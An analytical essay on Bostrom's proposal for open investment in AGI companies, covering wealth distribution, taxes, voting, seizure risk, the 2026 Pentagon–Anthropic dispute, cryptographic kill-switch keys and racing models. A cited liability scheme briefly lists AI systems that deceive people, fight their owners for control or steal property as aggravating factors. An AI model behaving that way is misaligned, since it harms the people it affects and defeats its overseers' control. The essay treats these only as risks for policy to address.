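The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure the size of the total. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which AGI eventually opens up the resources of space. One slightly generous person with 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1% of them, and everyone alive would receive about ten solar systems. The gift would barely change the coefficient, but nobody would lack anything that resources can supply. On this view, the precise distribution of shares matters little. Bostrom does not rely on this argument, because such wealth may never come, and people may become less generous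 if it does. Some people also care about having more than others, and abundance cannot give everyone that. A government afraid of falling behind may find owning shares more reassuring than hoping for a gift.

### Countries and citizens

Open investment would clearly spread the gains among countries more widely than a state project would. Bostrom notes that an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and 74% of its economy (85% after adjusting for price differences). If people owned AI companies in proportion to their wealth, about 64% of the profits would go to people outside the United States. UBS puts the American share of personal wealth in its sample at 35.7%, Western Europe's at 21.9% and Greater China's at 18.5%.

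The real split would probably favour Americans more than this, because they hold 79% of their gross wealth in financial assets, compared with 52% in mainland China and 26% in India, where people hold more of their wealth in property. Poor regions would get little either way. Latin America has 2.5% of the wealth in the sample, and the Middle East and South Africa together have 1.4%.

Most Americans, however, would do better from an equally shared state project, because wealth is so unequal within the United States. Average wealth is $696,277 per adult, but the median is $68,998. If AI companies paid out $1 trillion and everyone in the UBS sample owned shares in proportion to their wealth, an American with median wealth would receive about $133. Dividing the same sum equally among the country's roughly 265 million adults would give each about $3,770, or 28 times as much. Even dividing it equally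 among all 3.8 billion adults in the sample would give each about $260.

This is a political problem for OGI. Bostrom hopes that wide ownership will protect the companies from nationalisation, but the typical voter in the host country would own very little and could expect a large payment if the government took over and shared the proceeds, though that voter might reasonably doubt that the government would pay everyone equally. Bostrom acknowledges that publics who feel left out may resent a company with only private owners. Partly for this reason, he would like states, pension funds or perhaps a UN-controlled body to own some of the shares. He adds that fear of public hostility would give even a purely commercial company a reason to offer some of its tools free or at cost.

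### Taxes and competition

Bostrom expects taxes to widen OGI's lead. Governments would tax the companies' profits where they are based and shareholders' dividends and capital gains where the shareholders live, then spend the money on services for many people. But an appendix notes that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which weakens the argument considerably. If the United States took a fifth of the profits and spent it equally on Americans, that fifth would have a Gini coefficient of 0.958, higher than his estimate for shares. If the other four-fifths had a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all the profits would be at most about 0.92. It might be lower, because taxes would help many Americans who own few shares, but the money would do nothing for the world's poorest people.

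Taxes on dividends would reach more countries, though mainly those where many shareholders live. Only payments that cross borders are certain to reduce world inequality substantially. If governments or charities distributed a fraction *u* of the total equally to all people, the coefficient would be multiplied by (1 − *u*), so a 10% distribution would lower it from 0.91 to about 0.82. A state project could make the same payments, so the choice between a state project and investor-owned companies may depend less on who owns the shares than on which is more likely to send money abroad.

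Competition could spread the gains even if no company chose to share them. If there were several AGI companies, each would have to cut prices to keep its customers, so some of the possible profit would go to users instead of shareholders. The World Inequality Lab finds that the poorer half of humanity receives less than 10% of the world's income, but that is several times its 2% share of the wealth. If people benefited from cheap AI roughly in proportion to their incomes, poorer people would gain much more from low prices than from dividends. This assumes that they could use the products and that AI did not take away their incomes. It also applies mainly to OGI-N. A company with the only licence would have little reason to lower its prices, while a state project could choose to sell at cost.

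Low prices would, however, reduce the return on shares held by charities or public funds. For AGI to benefit the world through public shareholdings, the companies need to be very profitable, but competition that made products cheap for everyone would remove most of those profits.

### Votes

Bostrom applies his coefficients to both money and influence, but the two can differ greatly under OGI because share classes separate them. Suppose that a very small group, such as the founders, holds a fraction *v* of the votes, and that other investors hold the rest with the coefficient of 0.91 that he estimates for shares. The coefficient for votes is then

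*G* = 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − 0.91).

The coefficient for votes exceeds 0.958 once the group has more than about 53% of the votes. In the earlier example of AGI Corp, the B and C shares together carry two-thirds of the votes. If a few people owned all of them, the coefficient would be 0.97, and influence would be less evenly spread than in a state project where every American counted equally. Anthropic's founders have a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which is close to the 53% threshold.

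A Gini coefficient is a poor measure of control, because a group with 51% of the votes can win every ordinary ballot, however widely the other 49% are spread. An ordinary person wouldn't have much say over AGI either as a shareholder or as a citizen of a democracy with a state project. A small shareholder can vote on the company itself but will almost never affect the result. Citizens would have equal votes in national elections, but a single election covers hundreds of issues, and officials might keep the project secret.

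Many people also hold shares through funds whose managers vote for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three large American asset managers, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, according to a 2017 study that Bostrom cites. He compares them to elected representatives, since many people choose them to make decisions on their behalf. The comparison is generous to the fund managers, because their customers' influence is proportional to their money, and many choose a fund for its low fees without knowing how it votes. Under pass-through voting, a fund would let its investors decide how to vote their part of the shares. This would bring OGI closer to Bostrom's description, although many small investors might not bother to vote.

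### The founders' reward

Some of the largest gains would go to people who may have made AGI more dangerous, a fairness problem that worldwide averages don't show. Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, raised this objection in a comment on Bostrom's paper. By then the company was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation, so the stake he refused would have grown up to 170-fold, before accounting for dilution by new shares. He believed that Anthropic had invited people concerned about AI safety to invest so as to gain their implicit endorsement. As he recalled the terms, these investors would not have received votes, because the manager of a special investment vehicle would have voted on their behalf. He objected that the company could have used pass-through voting instead.

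Another commenter thought that refusing had achieved nothing, because Wei Dai's money would have been trivial beside the other investments and the founders would have become just as rich without him. The commenter also thought he could have invested while criticising the company in public. Someone else disagreed, arguing that early investors made more difference than later ones and that the approval of safety-minded people had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. They added that a company might exclude a critical investor from later rounds, and that an investor would lose a great deal of money by supporting regulation that reduced the company's value. The last reason applies to any owner, and OGI aims to create owners all over the world.

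Bostrom has a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and he points out that prevailing norms favoured the development of more advanced AI. He suggests that praise and blame may be a better response to the founders' conduct. He would allow an extra 10 percentage points of tax, which could start at gains of $1 trillion or at 1% of GDP.

Such a tax would change little. A founder with a gain of $2 trillion would pay an extra $100 billion, which is 5% of the gain and about $300 per American. A founder with a gain of $900 billion would pay nothing extra at the higher threshold. Bostrom says there is plenty of room for higher rates short of confiscation, so the model isn't tied to the small figure in his example. But Wei Dai's complaint is about rewarding people who increase the danger, and a tax based on the size of the gain treats careful and reckless founders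 alike.

A commenter proposed liability instead, citing a scheme by the economist Robin Hanson. If an AI system causes harm *H*, the company responsible would owe damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
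- it had a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from others.

For example, if *M* is $1 billion and *F* is 2, a system that caused $10 billion of harm and showed three of the signs would cost its company $88 billion.

This scheme answers Wei Dai better than a wealth tax does, because the penalty grows with the danger a company creates. It also avoids Bostrom's objection to retroactive punishment if governments adopt it before the harm occurs. The commenter recognised that damages might exceed what a company could pay, and suggested compulsory insurance. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the scheme depends on smaller accidents to make companies careful. A reckless company that happened to cause no accident would keep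 its full reward.

Another commenter would accept OGI only if regulators made companies put most of the new investment into safety research, and if existing owners' stakes were greatly diluted or redistributed. Forced redistribution would conflict with the property protections that Bostrom's model depends on. Ordinary dilution would not, since it happens whenever a company sells new shares. But it can be slow. Anthropic, for example, sold only about 5.8% of its equity in its IPO's basic offering.

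### Public funds that own AI shares

Some advocates of public ownership argue that AGI should belong to everyone because developers train it on knowledge that humanity has built up over centuries. This argument counts against ownership by one nation as much as against ownership by a few founders. It is also compatible with private management, since a public fund could buy shares and pass on the dividends while the company continued to run the research.

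Bostrom sees OGI as a way to put several such proposals into practice. Epstein's *Lead, Own, Share* (2025) calls for sovereign wealth funds for transformative AI. Under other proposals, governments would borrow the money to invest. These include a British plan from 2024, *Designing an AI Bond for Growth and Shared Prosperity in the UK*, and two working papers from 2025, Barnard and Hillebrandt's *Leveraging Public Debt* and Svarc and Hillebrandt's *Diversifying AI Ownership*.

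Barnard and Hillebrandt describe their idea as a self-financing hedge against unemployment. Governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, so they would lose revenue and spend more on welfare if AI replaced many workers. AI companies would probably be very profitable then, and shares in them could make up for some of the loss. Suppose a government borrows $100 billion for ten years at 4% to buy such shares and lets the interest accumulate. It will owe $148 billion. If the shares return 15% a year, they will be worth about $405 billion, leaving $257 billion to spend. If they lose half their value, the government will be $98 billion short.

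A government fund that borrows to buy shares in AI developers pays for itself only if the shares return more than the interest on the debt. Share prices in 2026 already reflect high hopes for AI, so a government could be right about the technology and still lose money. Losses would at least tend to come when AI had disappointed and fewer people had lost their jobs to it. The fund would fail as a hedge against job losses if AI displaced workers while competition kept the developers' profits low. Also holding shares in chip makers and other firms that might benefit from AI would reduce that risk but not remove it.

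The country that hosts the developers needs a fund less. A 21% tax on profits gives its government much the same income as a 21% stake without votes, and the government doesn't have to buy the shares. Other governments cannot tax the company's worldwide profits, so shares make more sense for them. However, the countries that would gain most are often the least able to buy shares. A tenth of a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation that OpenAI sought in September 2026, would cost $140 billion. That is less than $20 per person worldwide, but a poor country might have more urgent uses for the money, and few lenders would lend to it at 4%. National funds would therefore mostly move profits towards the citizens of rich countries and oil exporters, unless someone paid for a fund on behalf of everyone else.

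A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that governments buy existing shares on the stock market rather than new ones, so that their money would not speed up AI development. Part of that money would go to founders and early investors as they sold, which is the outcome Wei Dai objected to. Very large purchases would also raise share prices and make it cheaper for the companies to raise capital later. The suggestion works best for funds that are small compared with the market, but these would do the least to spread ownership.

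Governments already own shares in some of the companies involved, but a claim on future profits does not always bring much control. Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would buy 9.9% of the chip maker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In March 2024 Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

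More control would create a problem in the host country, where the shareholder would also be the regulator. If the US government owned a tenth of a $1.4 trillion developer, and an order to withdraw an unsafe model cut the share price by 30%, the order would cost the Treasury $42 billion. Officials might still issue it, but they would have a new reason to hesitate. If citizens received their dividends directly, voters would have the same reason to hesitate. An independent manager could handle the shares instead of the officials who set safety rules, but those officials would still know what their decisions would cost. Non-voting shares would not solve this problem, because the conflict comes from the government's financial stake.

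## Protecting investors from seizure by the host government

A government that owns part of an AI developer may be reluctant to regulate it and may also be tempted to seize the rest. OGI depends on the host government's promise not to seize it. Bostrom wants investors, ideally including rival powers, to have reasonable confidence in that promise before they buy.

Fear of seizure would make it more expensive to raise money. Suppose investors expect a company to earn a steady $100 billion a year and want a return of 10%. They will value it at $1 trillion. If they also see a 5% chance each year that the government will take the company without paying, the value in billions of dollars falls to

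*V* = 100 / (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 667.

The company would then have to sell one and a half times as large a stake to raise the same amount.

The government's promise not to seize the company becomes harder to keep as the company becomes more valuable. Bostrom expects an AGI company to be a tempting target if it makes enormous profits or becomes central to national security. Defence contractors have protected themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts. But an AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for their job losses.

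If a seizure cost the United States $500 billion in lawsuits, lost foreign investment and political damage, and the government paid the owners half of what the company was worth, taking a $600 billion company would leave the government $200 billion worse off, while taking a $10 trillion company would leave it $4.5 trillion better off. The side costs would probably rise with the size of the company, but they would have to reach $5 trillion to cancel the gain from taking the larger one. Full compensation would remove the financial gain at any size, so the government's incentive to seize a company depends heavily on how much the law would make it pay.

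### Property law and treaty law

Bostrom argues that shareholders in an American company have firmer legal protection than the members of an international project would have. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Foreign shareholders, including foreign states, can sue in American courts to enforce these protections. A treaty, such as the one behind Intelsat, is also the law of the land, but Bostrom points out that a later act of Congress overrides it under the "last-in-time" rule. The other countries in the treaty then have no remedy in American courts. Some treaties have no effect in those courts until Congress passes a law to implement them.

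His first example is nuclear cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing during the war that "full cooperation" would continue afterwards unless both sides ended it. After the Manhattan Project succeeded, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Because the Senate never voted on the wartime agreements, the case is weak evidence about treaties but better evidence about personal pledges by leaders, which are among the protections Bostrom proposes for AGI Corp.

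The second example did involve a treaty, in which the United States guaranteed the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota in 1868. The army seized the land in 1876–77, after gold was discovered there. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back, and Bostrom puts the unclaimed fund at around $2 billion today.

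The Supreme Court based that award on the Fifth Amendment. The case supports Bostrom's view that property law can provide a remedy after a treaty has failed, but the remedy took a century and did not include the land. A foreign government that bought shares in AGI Corp to gain a say over AGI would have a similar complaint after a seizure. Compensation might cover the price of its shares but would not restore its influence over the technology.

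Bostrom acknowledges that property rights have failed too. Before the Great Depression, many American contracts contained gold clauses, which entitled lenders to repayment in gold or its value. Congress cancelled these clauses in 1933, and the government then devalued the dollar. Bostrom cites *Perry v. United States* (1935) as a 5–4 decision upholding the cancellation under Congress's power over the currency. That description better fits *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, a case about private contracts decided the same day. Perry owned a government bond, and the Court held that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise to him. It still awarded him nothing extra because he had not shown a loss of purchasing power. Investors in AGI Corp could likewise persuade a court that the government had broken its promise and still recover very little.

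Wartime measures are a more serious problem for OGI because they affect the foreign investors Bostrom most wants to reassure. The Trading with the Enemy Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act have allowed American governments to freeze or seize foreign property during crises. Bostrom replies that courts have often reviewed these measures and that some owners later received compensation. But even a temporary freeze can do damage. Under his suggested ceiling of 20% per country, Chinese investors could own $280 billion of a $1.4 trillion company. If the United States froze those shares during a confrontation over Taiwan, the investors would lose their dividends and votes just when both governments most needed a reason for restraint.

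### Buying control at a discount

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, but does not otherwise limit what it can take. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* how this could make a seizure cheap. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still control the company. The remaining shareholders might sue for an "effective taking" of their property, but he thinks they would have a weaker case if the government kept running the business much as before.

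Anthropic has separated control from profits much more completely. The trust's share and the founders' share together control the company, but neither has a claim on profits. Porcaro argues that a government could seize these two shares alone. The government would owe some compensation, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but it might be far less than the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders could have trouble claiming the difference, because they bought into a public benefit corporation that had warned them its trust might act against their financial interests.

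AGI Corp's three share classes create a similar weakness. In the earlier example, shares with 4.6% of the profits carried a majority of the votes. If AGI Corp were worth $1.4 trillion and compensation were proportional to the shares' claim on profits, the government could seize control for about $65 billion. Courts generally measure compensation by what the owner lost, not what the government gained, so the strategic value of AGI might add little to the price. Bostrom wants founders and selected countries to hold extra votes, but he does not discuss whether this would make control cheaper to seize.

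Porcaro's scheme has never been tried, and he expects that judges might be sceptical of it. Shareholders could also argue that the president needed Congress's approval. He cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority. Engineers might also resign, but this would hurt the government less once AI systems could do most of the research, which is another reason to expect the promise to weaken as the technology improves.

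### When regulation becomes a taking

A government can also destroy a company's value without acquiring any shares. OGI deliberately lets the government halt dangerous work, so investors would need a way to tell a safety order from a disguised seizure.

American courts have no precise boundary between regulation and a taking, which requires compensation. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), they consider how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. A general safety standard that cut AGI Corp's value by a third would probably require no compensation. An order that stopped only AGI Corp, while a state laboratory took over its customers, would look much more like a taking.

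A complete ban is harder to judge. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule removing all economic value from land usually requires compensation. It added that owners of other business property should expect that new regulation might make that property worthless. Shareholders in an AI company might therefore receive nothing after an indefinite ban on AGI. Taxes are another gap in investors' protection. Bostrom counts a confiscatory tax as expropriation, but courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking.

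Stronger protection for investors would make safety measures more expensive for the government. If it promised to compensate shareholders for any long halt, it would owe $700 billion after one that cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company in half. Officials who were unsure whether a model was dangerous would then have a strong reason to let the work continue. Promising compensation only for unfair treatment would avoid this cost, but investors would have to trust officials and judges to recognise when safety was only a pretext.

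Regulation can already stop a company from selling a product with little warning. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The models returned after the department lifted the restrictions. Although Anthropic temporarily could not sell either model, a claim for compensation would probably have failed because the company kept its property throughout.

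### The dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic

A contract dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how far the US government will press a private developer. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

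*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and similar threats, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

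Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in early March, but did not carry out the threat to compel supply.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon suspended the government's measures. She said that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond first, and misused the statute.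 She left the department free to choose another supplier.

The other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

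The difference lay largely in the statutes. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute before Judge Lin concentrates on hostile or malicious conduct, while the one in Washington covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

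The judges also emphasised different facts. Judge Lin found that the two restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The Washington majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into its models. Both can be true if Claude is trained to refuse some requests but these two restrictions exist only in the contract. The department's supporters think the resulting uncertainty is reason enough to exclude a supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the risk of relying on a company that reserves control over lawful military uses.

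On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

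None of this was expropriation. The government took no shares, and Anthropic kept both its restrictions and nearly all its customers. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, although it told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as other contracts fell through. Its IPO went ahead in November with the Washington designation still in force, so investors evidently did not think the government was about to ruin the company.

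The case is still discouraging for OGI, because the government tried to cut the company off from thousands of other firms over two contract terms, rather than just declining to buy its product. Claude was useful to the military at the time, but hardly decisive. Courts restrained the government, and quickly in California, but it had two statutes available, and losing under one did not prevent it from winning under the other. A promise not to nationalise AGI Corp would still leave the government free to use procurement law, export controls and emergency powers.

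### Pledges, treaties and contracts

Bostrom suggests several ways to make the host government's promise more credible. The simplest is for leaders to pledge, when AGI Corp is founded and periodically afterwards, that they will not nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. The company would also lobby and try to win public support. A pledge is easy to make, and opponents of a later seizure could quote it, but the president who made it or a successor could disown it.

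He therefore wants to put the commitments into laws and treaties. Congress could narrow the powers that officials might misuse. In July 2026 it was considering a defence bill that would prohibit officials from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A later Congress could repeal such a law or override a treaty.

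A contract can at least make it expensive for a later Congress to go back on the government's promises. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing ones, but Congress then abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts, although the new law remained in force. The United States could sign similar contracts with AGI Corp, promising damages for a forced sale of foreign shares or a special tax. Such contracts would strengthen Bostrom's proposal considerably, but they would protect investors' money better than their control of the company.

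### Assets abroad and influential shareholders

AGI Corp could also put some of its property beyond the US government's reach. It could build data centres in several countries, keep copies of its model weights there and assign some intellectual property to foreign holding companies. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. Bostrom takes inspiration from oil and mining companies, which use similar methods in countries with unstable governments. The US government might be less inclined to attempt a seizure that would miss important assets.

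Spreading assets across countries protects data centres better than models. A government that seizes an oil field in Texas does not get the company's field in Norway, but a government that seizes one copy of a model's weights has the whole model. Copies abroad would keep it from being the only one with the model, but would not stop it from using the model. With data centres, a government that seized half of AGI Corp's computing capacity would have to find the rest elsewhere. Even then, American courts could order the company's American executives to bring assets home.

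Moving assets abroad also exposes them to other governments. Suppose AGI Corp operates in five countries, each with an independent 2% chance per year of seizing the data centres on its territory or letting a spy copy the weights. The chance of at least one incident is then about 10% a year. Theft is worse than seizure in one respect, because a stolen model cannot be returned. Bostrom recommends dispersal only as far as security allows, which may not be very far for the most capable models.

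Bostrom relies more on influential shareholders, who would oppose a seizure because they would lose money. Multinationals have used the same method, bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when building in countries whose courts they distrust. This method has an advantage over a pledge because the shareholders' potential losses grow with the company. Someone with $10 million of stock in a $1 trillion company would have $100 million to defend if the company's value rose tenfold.

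But the government could buy off the shareholders with the most political influence. It might pay American shareholders the full value of their shares and foreign shareholders half, or exempt pension funds from a special tax. Foreign owners would then have few allies in Washington. Bostrom's mechanism is strongest against measures that hurt all shareholders equally, and a careful government could avoid such measures.

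### Keys held by several countries

The most unusual measure would let other countries switch off AGI Corp's data centres in the United States. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets it send messages nobody else can forge. The data centres would check for these messages at regular intervals and keep running only if at least *N* countries had sent one. To stop them, enough countries must withhold their messages to leave fewer than *N*, which means

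*M* − *N* + 1 countries.

Suppose nine countries have keys and the data centres need messages from four of them to keep running. The data centres would still run if five countries withheld their messages, but would stop if a sixth did too, because only three messages would arrive. This matches Bostrom's suggestion that any two-thirds of the countries should be able to halt the company until they are satisfied that it is respecting their rights, but that no single country should be able to.

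If *N*, the number of messages required, is four, the United States could defeat the scheme by persuading four of the nine countries to keep sending messages, or by stealing their keys. Raising *N* to seven would make a takeover harder to sustain, but any three countries could then shut down the company, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute.

| Messages needed | Countries that must withhold | Chance of a shutdown |
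|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9% |
| 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 91% |

The last column assumes that each country independently has an even chance of withholding its message after an American seizure. Real governments would watch one another and respond to American pressure. If two of the nine were close American allies that would never withhold their messages, a shutdown under the four-message rule would require at least six of the other seven to withhold theirs, and the chance of a shutdown would fall from 25% to about 6%.

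A shutdown would also hurt the countries that ordered it. Their investors would own shares in a company that could not operate, and their hospitals and banks might depend on its systems. The threat of a shutdown deters a seizure only if the US government believes those countries would accept these losses. Because the data centres would be in the United States, the government could also try to replace the equipment that checks the messages, or copy the weights to data centres without it. The designers would have to build the check so deeply into the chips that removing it took months or destroyed the chips.

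Off-switches create security risks even if nobody intends to expropriate investors. Hackers could attack the system that receives the messages and shut down all the data centres without stealing any keys. A hostile country could withhold its message during a war and press five others to do the same. The keys might not make AI safer either, though some people worried about safety might welcome foreign countries being able to halt development. Bostrom proposes the keys to protect investors, and the countries holding them might be unwilling to stop a dangerous system that was making them rich.

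The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it would not tolerate foreign governments holding keys that could switch off any system it relied on. It regarded Anthropic's two restrictions on use as a threat to its supply chain, and the Washington court accepted a reading of the law under which a supplier's good intentions do not matter. Foreign governments able to switch off the data centres would fit that reading much more easily than Anthropic did. AGI Corp would have to install the keys before the military came to depend on its systems, and the plan to install them could give the government a reason to take control first.

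## Whether foreign shareholders would race less

Bostrom wants to reassure foreign investors partly because he hopes their shares will make the race to AGI less dangerous. If a rival country expects to gain nothing from an American company's success, it has a reason to rush its own project, skimp on safety or sabotage the company. Owning shares would give its government and citizens part of the profits and a small say in which products the company sells, so they would have less to fear from losing the race.

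Bostrom concedes that this is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals abandon their own projects. Even if they owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect their ownership, they might continue because it could still refuse to sell them the most capable systems. He claims only that shares might reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. He argues that an American state project or a privately held company would give rivals stronger reasons to race than OGI would.

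### A model of racing teams

Bostrom had earlier helped develop a mathematical version of this idea. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

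A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers another team's victory as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

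*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this formula gives a value above 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which falls as enmity falls. Armstrong and colleagues find the same effect both when teams know only their own skill and when they know everyone's.

With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 leads to a 50% chance of disaster. Suppose each side then acquires a fifth of the other's project, keeps four-fifths of its own, and cares only about profits. Each side now gains a quarter as much from the other's success as from its own, so enmity falls to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 33%. With five teams, the same fall in enmity reduces the risk only from 80% to 73%. This supports Bostrom's modest claim, because shared ownership makes the race safer even though nobody drops out.

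The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity, so Chinese ownership of American companies would not be enough to produce these results. Americans would also need to own part of the Chinese projects. The model excludes teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

In another of their results, which is less favourable to OGI, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone knows everyone's skill. Reducing enmity to 0.75 lowers it to 56%, which is still higher than the 50% for teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing. If stock exchange disclosures revealed enough to rivals about a company's progress, they could therefore increase risk more than shared ownership reduces it. The effect would probably be much smaller in practice, because developers already publish many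 of their results. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust.

### When holding back pays

Every team in that model races, but a government can also decide not to. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a safe outcome if a rival country holds back and a 70% chance if it races, and that racing gives it a 40% chance of winning. It values its own safe victory at 1, the other side's at *v*, and a disaster at 0. Holding back is worth 0.9*v*. Racing is worth

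0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) = 0.28 + 0.42*v*.

Holding back is the better choice only if the country values the other side's victory at least 58% as much as its own (*v* ≥ 0.28/0.48 ≈ 0.58), which means an enmity of no more than 0.42.

Bostrom says rivals might race less if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of losing control of a superintelligence, or if an American company's lead were so large that competing was futile. Either situation would make the required value much lower.

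| Situation | Safe if rival holds back | Safe if rival races | Chance that racing wins | Value of the other side's victory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 90% | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| Racing is far more dangerous | 90% | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| Rival is far behind | 90% | 70% | 5% | 15% |

A modest stake could change the decision in the second and third situations. But the rival's government would have to believe these numbers, and it might suspect that American warnings about the danger of racing are meant to protect an American lead.

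Shares are much less likely to change the decision in the first example. Suppose that half the value of winning comes from profits and half from military security. Bostrom's suggested ceiling of 20% for any one country would limit it to a fifth of the profits, adding 0.1 to *v*. Security would have to add the other 0.48 out of a possible 0.5, so the country would have to feel about 97% as secure after an American victory as after its own. Cheap AI products and new medicines would also favour holding back, but only if the United States let the country have them.

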